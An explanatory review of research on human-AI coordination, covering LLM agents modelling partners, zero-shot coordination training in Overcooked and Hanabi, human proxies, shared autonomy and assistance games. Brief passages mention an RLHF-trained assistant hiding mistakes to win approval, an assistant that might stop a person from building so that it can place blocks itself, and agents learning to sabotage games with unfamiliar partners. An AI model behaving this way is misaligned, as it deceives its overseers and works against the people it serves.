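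In some runs, agents in the same room could see each other's current activity, such as picking up an apple. In others, they automatically pooled what they knew about where objects were. The researchers also ran every combination with and without an instruction to predict the partner's next action before choosing one's own. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek completed the most tasks:

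| Information available to DeepSeek V3.2 | Unnecessary work, no prediction | Simulation steps, no prediction | Success, no prediction | Success with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.2% | 3,857 | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| Pooled knowledge of objects | 34.8% | 2,951 | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| Partner's activity | 28.1% | 3,112 | 83.6% | 78.4% |
| Both | 27.5% | 2,794 | 82.4% | 80.0% |

Seeing the partner's activity reduced unnecessary work for all four models. Pooling knowledge made the tasks about a quarter shorter for DeepSeek and Gemini but hardly changed how often they succeeded. For Llama 8B, the smallest model, pooling alone lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. The pooled information did not show which agent it came from, and Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that this model could not connect an unexplained change in the house with its partner's actions. When Llama 8B had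 both the pooled knowledge and a view of its partner's activity, its success rate was 62.3%.

The instruction to predict lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. It also made the agents mention their partner much more often, so frequent mentions are poor evidence that an agent understands its partner. One likely explanation for the lower success is that an agent leaves a job it expects its partner to do, and then neither does it.

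The best model predicted the right type of next action for its partner, such as picking something up, only about 35% of the time. Accuracy is higher if naming the partner's current action also counts, but that requires only observation. The two Llama models were wrong more than half the time even when they had the location of everything in the house.

For these four models, information about what the partner was doing was more useful than an instruction to guess what it would do next. But these results don't show that predicting a partner is useless. Each reply was limited to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the prediction may have left less room for the agent's own plan. The instruction also came with a longer prompt, and the simulated human was another language model.

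### What human collaborators were thinking

To find out whether a model understands a human partner, researchers need some record of what the person was thinking. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, collected such records from 25 pairs of people. In each pair, a guide had a map with a route on it and typed instructions to a follower, who had to draw the route on a map without one. The participants described their thoughts at three points during the task. Afterwards, they labelled each of their actions with how clear the team's goal was, how well their partner seemed to understand them, and what they were trying to do. The dataset contains 2,987 labelled actions.

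Chen and colleagues then had six models predict the labels from the task history. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the follower's view of the team's goal 68 to 72% of the time, their view of the partner 70 to 75%, and their own reasoning 59 to 60%. For guides, the figures were 35 to 41%, 36 to 37% and 29 to 32%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet also predicted followers much better than guides. A follower's thoughts depend heavily on instructions in the chat, while a guide can plan ahead without writing anything down.

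The higher figures are less impressive because participants chose the label "understood and aligned" for their partner about 65% of the time in an average test session, so a model could do fairly well by always guessing it. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, reached 84% on this question for followers after training on labels from other pairs. It may have learned something about how people collaborate, or partly just which labels are common. The labels are also imperfect evidence, because people may reconstruct their reasons afterward.

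In another test, the models had to predict the person's next action. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the follower's real labels, which is more than any agent would have in practice. Its accuracy at predicting the type of action rose by only two percentage points, from 56% to 58% when the guide could see the drawing and from 59% to 61% when the guide could not. Either these broad labels are consistent with many different actions, or the model made little use of them.

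### Reasoning at the right depth

An agent can also reason too much about its partner. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B agents that reason about their partner at levels 0 to 2. Each agent above level 0 expects its partner to be one level below it.

In one test, two agents repeatedly choose A or B and earn points only if their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A. A level-0 agent switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. A pair therefore succeeds if one agent is at level 1 and the other is at level 0 or 2. Other pairs fail because two level-1 agents both stay, and agents at levels 0 and 2 all switch.

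When the agents remembered only the previous round, all pairs one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points and the other pairs earned nothing. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, pairs one level apart took 44 to 51 steps to deliver a soup, while the others averaged between 84 and the limit of 100. The right depth therefore depends on the partner, and a deeper model of the partner is not always better.

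Mu and colleagues also built an agent that works out its partner's level during the task. It predicts what a partner at each of the three levels would do, then responds to the level whose predictions have been most accurate so far. This worked well with partners who stayed at one level. But when two such agents played the A-or-B game together, they earned no points, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. A version that chose between the levels at random, favouring those with better records, averaged 64 to 68 points.

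Matching levels matters less when several responses would work. With three options instead of two, and more randomness in the model's choices, mismatched pairs averaged 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74. The adaptive agents' advantage was also small in a wider Overcooked test with varied partners, where they averaged 48 to 49 steps, as did an agent trained conventionally with a population of partners.

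### How well people understand the AI

If a model is a poor judge of its partner, the person may be able to compensate. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. On average, people answered 55.5% correctly alone. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, even though Llama alone answered only 39% correctly.

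Riedl and Weidmann separated the two kinds of ability with a statistical model that gives each person one score for working alone, θ, and another for working with an AI, κ. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))), where ability is θ when the person works alone and κ when they work with the AI. A question's difficulty can also change when an AI is available. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1 in both situations. Someone with a θ of 1 and a κ of 2 has a 50% chance of answering correctly alone and a 73% chance with the AI. Someone with a θ of 0 and a κ of 2.5 has a 27% chance alone and an 82% chance with the AI.

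Changes of rank like this occur in the data. The two abilities correlated at only 0.34, although the correlation rose to 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which allowed a more precise estimate. People with lower solo ability gained the most from the AI, partly because the best performers had less room to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann then used language models to score people's prompts for perspective-taking, or signs that the person was considering what the AI knew or could do. People with higher scores did better with the AI. Their scores were not clearly linked to how well they did alone, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a link. People also tended to get better replies on questions where their prompts showed more perspective-taking than was usual for them. This makes it less likely that differences in experience with AI fully explain why people with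 higher scores did better with it.

The study is observational, however, and the measure comes from the same prompts that the AI answered. A clear, complete prompt may get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about the AI's point of view. The researchers controlled for the length and readability of prompts, which removes only part of this problem. They suggest that only the person adapts to their partner in these conversations. That fits their finding that the benefit followed a general pattern across people and questions, but they did not directly measure whether either model adapted.

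## How do machines prepare for partners they have never met, and does it work with people?

An agent's training shapes how it plays before it has seen a new partner do anything. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play and others with a simple model of human behaviour, then had people play Overcooked with them. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. Because human data is expensive to collect, many later researchers have tried to do without it. Some train the agent with a wide variety of artificial partners, while others change the training so that the agent doesn't pick up arbitrary conventions.

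### Why self-play leads to private conventions

Self-play searches for the pair of policies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the average total reward when one player follows π₁ and the other follows π₂. This objective does not reward either policy for working well with any other partner.

In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, two cooks walk around a central counter and block each other unless they go the same way round. Suppose that early in training an agent goes clockwise 55% of the time. Its partner is a copy with the same tendency, so a clockwise move is slightly less likely to cause a collision than an anticlockwise one. Training makes clockwise moves more common, which increases their advantage, until both copies go clockwise almost every time. Another training run may produce agents that go anticlockwise. Agents from either run don't have much experience with a partner who goes the other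 way.

Carroll and colleagues found that their self-play agents usually expected movement in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

To build their human model, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing, with 12 to 17 usable games in each of five kitchens. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to choose the actions that people chose in similar situations. They used half of the recordings to create a training partner for the new agent, and the other half to create a human proxy, a stand-in for a person that they used only for testing.

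Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded 41 games that were broken or in which the person mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play was just short of significance (p = 0.06). The differences were also smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy could not do.

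### Training with a varied population of partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Then they trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

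E[J(π, p)], with p drawn from the population P.

The new agent should get the highest possible average reward across the whole population of partners. Suppose half the partners in Coordination Ring go clockwise and half go anticlockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise might deliver ten soups with each clockwise partner and two with each anticlockwise partner, an average of six. An agent that watches its partner briefly and then follows might deliver nine with everybody, so training favours following. The partners do not learn at this stage, so the new agent has to adapt to them. Training with partners that also adapt is a different problem.

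The new agent did much better when it also trained with the earlier, less skilled versions of its partners. Paired with a human proxy, it and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the researchers left those versions out of training. With untrained partners, the average fell from 8.6 to 1.0. People in the later experiment often stood still, which a fully trained self-play partner rarely does but an unskilled one may do a lot. Deliveries with the proxy rose from 8.4 with four self-play agents in the training population to 10.6 with 32, and hardly changed when more were added.

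In that experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model, and people preferred it to all the others. However, Strouse and colleagues built that human model from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. The result shows that training with varied artificial partners can work better than training with a small amount of human data, but it doesn't show that human data is unnecessary.

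An agent can train with many skilled partners and still be unprepared for a person with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every self-play agent learns to make onion soup, so the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which trains with them, never meets a partner who dislikes onions, and it spoils the person's tomato soup. More self-play runs would not help, because they would all maximise the same reward.

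Other methods create variety deliberately. BRDiv, which Rahman, Fosong and colleagues introduced in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2023), looks for partners that require different responses. It trains each partner pᵢ together with its own best response, bᵢ. A simplified version of the objective is to maximise

Σᵢ J(pᵢ, bᵢ) + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ [J(pᵢ, bᵢ) − J(pᵢ, bⱼ)].

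The first sum rewards each partner for doing well with its own best response. The second adds a bonus, weighted by α, if the partner does worse with a response meant for a different partner. Two cooks who both go clockwise but hold their plates differently earn no bonus, because the same response suits both. If one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and a matching response earns 10 points while a mismatched one earns 2, each cook contributes a bonus of 8α.

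An agent rewarded for failing with other partners may learn to recognise an unfamiliar partner and sabotage the game, which lowers the score without adding a useful new convention. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), discourages this by also training agents to cooperate from situations that mismatched pairs have reached. In a test with people in Coordination Ring, it was the only method to score significantly higher than the average people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The convention that ordinary self-play would have found was the best match in only about half the situations where conventions mattered.

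*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, which uses a population of players to generate new partners. It trains a model on recorded games, played by artificial agents or people, to summarise each player's style as a short list of numbers, z. Choosing new values of z generates new partners, and the agent learns to maximise E[J(π, p_z)], its average reward over the styles the model can produce. If only a few human games are available, GAMMA can use them to favour styles that resemble human play. Liang and colleagues found that GAMMA improved performance with real people whether they trained the model on simulated or human games.

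### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues tested on the lever game, addresses the problem without a population. A designer first lists the symmetries of the task, meaning the ways to relabel it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, the rules treat all five colours alike, so swapping red with blue throughout makes no difference. During training, each copy of the agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling. The objective is to maximise

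E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn at random from the list of symmetries.

The agent has to do well with a partner whose policy is the same as its own except for the relabelling φ. If the agent learned that a hint of "red" means "discard your oldest card", its partner might attach that meaning to "green" instead. This convention would usually fail, so training discourages it. Training does not discourage a rule such as "a hint about a card's colour means you should keep it", because that rule works for every colour.

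Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and tested every pair. Two of the methods also included an auxiliary task of predicting whether the agent's own cards are playable.

| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
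| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The two kinds of agent score almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, so that test alone would not have shown how differently they do with new partners. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. Those averages include games that ended after three wrong plays, which happened in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so that score was a very poor guide to how it would do with people.

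Two firms that agree to use Other-Play might still write different code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested whether such differences matter, using several implementations of Other-Play in the cooperative game Yokai. Agents from different implementations worked together about as well as agents from separate runs of the same implementation. This supports the usual way of testing zero-shot coordination, although only for one method in one game.

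Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Swapping the colours leaves this convention intact, but a new partner would have no reason to guess it.

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to remove such codes too. Their agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had produced them, but expects future actions to come from π₁, the policy it is learning. At the first level of training, π₀ picks actions at random, so the agent assumes a hint carries no hidden message and can learn only its literal content.

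Let τᵢ be everything player *i* has seen and done so far, and τ a possible complete history that includes the hidden cards. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the agent's belief as B(τ | τᵢ) = P(τ | τᵢ, π₀). The agent then picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ_τ B(τ | τᵢ) Q(τ, a),

where Q(τ, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes that action and both players follow π₁ afterwards.

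Suppose a Hanabi game has just begun and a partner tells an agent that one of its cards is red. Only a 1 can start the red stack, and three of the ten red cards are 1s, so the card has a 30% chance of being playable, ignoring the other cards in view. A first-level agent would wait for a second hint giving the card's rank. Waiting uses more of the limited hints than a convention that a colour hint means "play this card", but it works with anyone who gives accurate hints.

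Designers can then repeat the process by training a second-level agent that assumes past actions came from the first-level policy. Because that policy gives hints for a reason, the second-level agent can infer more from those actions. Each level builds on the one below, and the method converges to a unique policy instead of choosing arbitrarily among several, so separately trained agents can develop the same conventions.

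Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far Hanabi players go beyond the literal information in the hints and visible cards. They calculated the probability that each played card would fail given only that information, then subtracted the actual failure rate. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for first-level agents and 21.7 for fifth-level agents. It grew because the higher-level agents played riskier-looking cards and still rarely failed. Human pairs from an online Hanabi community had a gap of 26.2 points.

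### Testing agents with imitations of people

Testing hundreds of agents with real people would be slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built human proxies for their 2025 Hanabi challenge. They started with behaviour cloning on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the same online community. Clones of human play often failed when a game took an unfamiliar turn, so the researchers improved them with reinforcement learning, using the training loss

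(1 − λ) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + λ × D(clone, proxy).

D measures how much the proxy's action probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ sets how strongly training discourages such differences. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, while the finished proxies did so in 0.1% or less. In situations from games that neither had trained on, the two-player proxies chose the person's action 63% of the time and had it among their four most likely choices 95% of the time. They also gave hints about as often as people did.

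Entrants receive 1,858 two-player games to train on, if they want human data, and the organisers keep the proxies on their own server. These are some of the initial two-player results:

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a human clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
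| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 0 |
| Human clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

Two human proxies playing together averaged 22.76, so Off-Belief Learning came close to that score without any human data. A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset averaged 22.59, which suggests that the method's weaker result in the table came from having so few games. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than it had in Overcooked. Dizdarević and colleagues trained it with 144 partners from 36 training runs, but Hanabi hints can carry so many private meanings that 36 runs may cover only a few. However, they trained only one such agent, and they tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 in only 100 games. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so its result is not a good guide to what current models can do.

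Scoring well with a proxy is good evidence that an agent can follow the common conventions of the people in the proxy's data. Those people all played by one community's published conventions, so the agent may still confuse a family playing Hanabi for the first time. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of their proxies requires direct play with people.

Cloning may also lose the less common parts of human play. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examined the finesse, a move in which a player hints at one card to get their partner to play another. In the clearest examples, the play had a 69.6% chance of failing based on the literal information alone, but people failed only 5.7% of the time. Level-5 Off-Belief Learning agents almost never made this move, although they matched people on the much more common play of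 a card immediately after a colour hint.

Fukushima and Puphal then trained a clone on 1,700 human games. It kept the common convention, but on plays that followed a colour hint about another card, its convention gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. This was slightly worse than the literal information would predict. A person might have misread these hints too, because the clone's partner was a level-5 agent, whose hints seldom carry that meaning. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games. Those proxies may have kept more of the rare conventions, since the researchers' clones of artificial agents improved a lot with more data.

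People can adapt to a partner in ways that a proxy does not reproduce. The Hanabi proxies take earlier moves in the current game into account, but their training ends before the test. A person who plays ten games with the same odd partner may play much better with it by the tenth. Tests with proxies can therefore underestimate an agent whose habits are strange but easy to learn. Proxies are still useful for choosing which agents to test with people. In Strouse and colleagues' Overcooked experiments, the agent that did best with the proxy also did best with human participants.

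### New partners in new kitchens

A household robot has to cope with unfamiliar people and unfamiliar homes, but most Overcooked research tests new partners in the same kitchen where the agent trained. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, maximises

E[J(π, p; m)], with partner p drawn from a population and kitchen m from a generator of random layouts.

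They trained each partner in self-play across many kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The new agent then trained with 18 of these partners. It also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, including its partner's actions, and its training objective penalized wrong predictions. Without this prediction task, it scored lower with other agents. In the household experiment by Szlatincsán and colleagues, asking language models to predict their partner mostly made them less successful. In the kitchen study, prediction shapes what the agent learns during training and doesn't use up space in a reply.

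Earlier research found that self-play across many kitchens could be enough to prepare an agent for new people. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with their own method in a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, the agent trained in self-play earned about half as much as the agent trained with their method.

The researchers then had 73 people each play a 200-step game with each of six agents in one of two standard Overcooked kitchens. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other agents had trained specifically for them. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. By one measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, its training population was less varied than the three other populations measured,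 including CoMeDi's, so training with a more varied set of partners does not always prepare an agent better.

The agent's behaviour also depended on its partner's skill. In one situation, the agent holds an onion near a pot that contains one onion, while a pot further away contains two. It usually uses the nearer pot if its partner is well trained, and leaves the partner to add the last onion. When the partner is less skilled, the agent tends to complete the further pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking. The study tested the agent with people in only two layouts of a familiar game, which is very different from a new home with different tools and jobs.

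*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) describes an agent designed to divide up work more as people do. In the game Overcooked, one policy chooses a job, such as fetching an onion, and another works out the movements. A partner's exact route then matters less than which job is still free. The agent outperformed earlier methods with both unfamiliar agents and people, and performed better when the kitchen changed.

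### What a team score can hide

Two partners can earn a high score without cooperating. When Carroll and colleagues first trained agents directly with a competent human model, most agents never learned to play well, because they could collect the shared reward while the model did the cooking. The researchers had to start training in self-play and introduce the human model gradually.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring interdependence, or how much each partner relies on what the other does. In the cooking game Overcooked, one cook's action depends on the other's if the other made it possible, as when one picks up an onion the other left on the counter. Two cooks who make three soups each on their own score the same as two who make six by passing ingredients, but only the second pair is interdependent. Biswas and colleagues paired leading Overcooked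 agents with models of human players and with real people, and found consistently low interdependence, even in teams with high scores.

A team can work well with low interdependence. In a wide kitchen with two pots, for example, working separately may be the fastest plan. Measuring interdependence is most useful when working together helps, as in a kitchen where passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them round it.

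Individual moves can also show how one partner affects the other. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 Hanabi games that 228 people had played with one of three agents. Two agents chose hints by considering what they wanted the person to do, while the third, Outer, gave informative hints without considering this. Based on the literal information alone, the cards people played had a similar risk of failing with all three agents, at 38 to 41%. But people's plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer and 14.4% with the more successful of the other two. Although two participants made more than half of the human moves, the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same people's games with different agents, so it was not due only to who played with which agent.

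People can also prefer one agent to another when both score about the same. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 Hanabi study in which Siu and colleagues found that people preferred a rule-based agent to one trained by reinforcement learning, even though their scores were similar and the learned agent used Other-Play, a method designed to make agents easier to work with. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people preferred the agent trained with a human model to one trained in a population of agents that all learned together, although teams with the two agents delivered similar numbers of soups.

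Participants in that study said they wanted different things from a partner. One complained that some partners did not adapt to what the participant was doing. Another found it most efficient when a partner chose a role and stuck to it, which left the other role free. These preferences can conflict, because an agent that keeps changing roles to suit its partner is harder to plan around.

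## How does shared autonomy divide control between a person and a machine?

When a person and an algorithm share control of one robot arm, the system has to turn the person's joystick command and the machine's plan into a single movement many times a second. In the classical approach, the machine infers the person's goal from their commands, plans its own movement towards that goal, and then arbitrates between its plan and the person's command.

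### Policy blending

In the bottle task, the machine can use inverse planning to estimate which bottle the person wants. It then works out how it would move if it had to reach the more likely bottle by itself. In 2013, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave the last step a general form, policy blending, which Javdani and colleagues describe as one of the most widely used methods:

u = (1 − β) · u_person + β · u_machine.

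Here u is the velocity the arm receives, and β is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. (This is not the β from the inverse-planning formula.) Suppose the person pushes forward at 10 centimetres per second while the machine would move left at the same speed. If β is 0.3, the arm moves forward at 7 centimetres per second and left at 3.

In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, the machine's share of control, β, depended on its confidence. They calculated confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero, so the machine helped more as the hand got closer to the goal. Several older schemes also amount to rules for setting β. For example, if a robot takes over completely once it is confident enough, its β jumps from 0 to 1.

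Blending is simple and quick to compute, but nothing checks that the combined movement is safe. If the person steers left around a vase and the machine steers right, an equal blend can hit the vase, although either path alone would have been safe.

Suppose the machine guesses that the person wants the left bottle and moves the arm left. If it then counts that movement as evidence of what the person wants, it becomes more confident in its own guess. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by updating the machine's belief only on the person's inputs, not on where the arm goes.

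### Helping before the goal is certain

A machine that waits for a confident prediction may spend most of the task waiting. Javdani and colleagues tested this with a feeding task, in which people steered a robot's fork towards one of several bites on a plate. On average, a blending system helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. Yet much of the early work was the same whichever bite the person wanted, because the fork always had to turn to the right angle and approach the plate.

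Hindsight optimisation, which Javdani and colleagues applied to shared autonomy in 2015, lets the machine help during this time. For every possible goal, it estimates the cost that would remain after each action, such as the time still needed. It then averages these costs according to its belief:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a, u).

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g. Q_g is the cost of taking action *a* from position *x* when the person's input is *u*, and then acting as well as possible for that goal. The machine chooses the action with the lowest average cost across the goals, weighted by their probabilities.

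Suppose the hand is some way in front of the two bottles and can move left, forward or right:

| Move | Remaining cost, left bottle | Remaining cost, right bottle | Average at 50% belief in left | Average at 70% | Average at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Forward | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Right | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

When the machine is 70% confident that the person wants the left bottle, moving forward is slightly better than moving left. The average cost of moving left is 6 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the person wants the left bottle, so moving left becomes the best choice once *p* is above 0.75. A system that waited for 80% confidence would give no help at 70%, even though moving forward brings the hand closer to both bottles. If the hand were directly between the bottles, no move would bring it closer to both, and the machine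 would have to wait for more evidence.

The method calculates these costs as if the machine will know the goal for certain after its next action. This makes the estimates too optimistic but fast to compute. The approximation ran 50 times a second, whereas solving the full POMDP is impractical when the arm can move continuously. But the method assigns no value to an action that would only help the machine find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared autonomy, because the person keeps supplying evidence through the joystick and may be frustrated by a robot that moves just to test them.

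With hindsight optimisation, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input than with blending, in both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task. They preferred it for feeding but had no clear preference for grasping. In the feeding task, they said early help with positioning the fork was the most useful. In the gift-wrapping task, people spent less time idle or colliding with the robot. The total time did not consistently improve, because a system that commits to one prediction can use a better motion planner. The method also assumes that the person has one fixed goal, which the robot's actions will not change.

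### Assistance games

A machine can calculate separate costs for two bottles or a few bites of food, but not for every house that a person might want to build. Assistance games are a more general model that covers both situations. The person and the machine act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The hidden state is θ, a description of what the person wants, and the aim is to maximise

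J = E[Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_person, a_machine; θ)].

This is the expected total reward, where s_t is the state of the world at time *t* and γ can make later rewards count for less. If the person's policy is fixed, finding the machine's best response means solving a POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) classifies the 2015 work by Javdani and colleagues as a small assistance game.

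Assistance games are a proposed alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. RLHF can reward an assistant for anything that wins approval, including hiding a mistake. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the assistant gains nothing by hiding a mistake and can benefit from asking a question. This argument applies to an ideal version of the game, but in practice the assistant trains with a simulated person and may help real people badly if the simulation is wrong.

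Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house, which could be any of about 10^400 designs. Each correct addition or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

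Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search algorithm then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and pick a good one. The network also learns to imitate the search, and the trained assistant did just as well without searching. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

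A good simulated person was hard to make. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Models that only imitated them predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Models trained only to earn reward built much faster than real people. They chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

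Sixteen participants then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation and with an expert human helper, in random order and without being told anything about the helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero inferred several ways to help from what participants did. For instance, after a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove similar ones.

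The study is stronger evidence that large assistance games can be solved than that they beat the usual training methods. The imitation assistant learned from simulated building and only nine sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF itself, because a single step to the left or right is hard to judge in this game. The participants also had a blueprint, so they always knew exactly what they wanted.

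### When the machine has the wrong goal

With any of these methods, a wrong inference makes the machine work against its user. If the robot assigns a high probability to the wrong bottle, the person has to overcome its help as well as control the arm. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty people used a game controller to make a robot pick items out of a crowded box. One of the systems took into account every item's distance from the gripper, so it could pull the gripper towards an item next to the one the person wanted. People took an average of 24.7 seconds per item with it and often called its behaviour abrupt. They rated it 3.0 out of 7 for understanding their intentions.

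One solution is to increase the machine's authority gradually. Genua and colleagues' own controller infers the goal from the joystick and from where the person looks on the screen. It then calculates the entropy of its belief, H = −Σ_g b(g) log b(g), which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Dividing by the highest possible value gives Ĥ, a number from 0 to 1. Leaving out the arm's orientation and safety limits, the controller plans a movement that minimises

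Ĥ × (distance from the person's commanded position)² + (1 − Ĥ) × Σ_g b(g) × (distance from goal g)².

If six items are equally likely, Ĥ is 1 and the person has full control. If one item has a probability of 50% and the others 10% each, the machine's part of the formula has a weight of about 0.16. If those probabilities are 90% and 2%, the weight is about 0.73.

People took 4.4 seconds per item with this controller and 11.2 seconds with another system, which already knew the right item but left the person in control until the gripper was close. Participants felt about equally in control with both (5.65 and 5.80 out of 7), although the new controller's average level of autonomy was about three times as high. People may not mind a machine doing most of the work if it is going where they want. But Genua and colleagues did not test their controller without eye tracking, so the improvement may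 come more from better inference than from how control is shared.

Entropy also measures how concentrated a belief is, not whether it is correct. If two of the six items have a probability of 50% each, Ĥ is about 0.39, so the machine's part of the formula has most of the weight and pulls the gripper towards a point midway between the two items. If the machine assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong item, its part has even more weight.

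When a person changes their mind, perhaps after finding that an object is out of reach, a machine can remain confident in the old goal. It has built up evidence for that goal, so its belief may take a while to shift. *GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a neural network that estimates from the last three seconds of a robot's motion whether its operator has just switched targets. If so, the system reduces its belief in the old target more quickly, provided that recent motion no longer supports it, and strengthens its belief in the alternatives.

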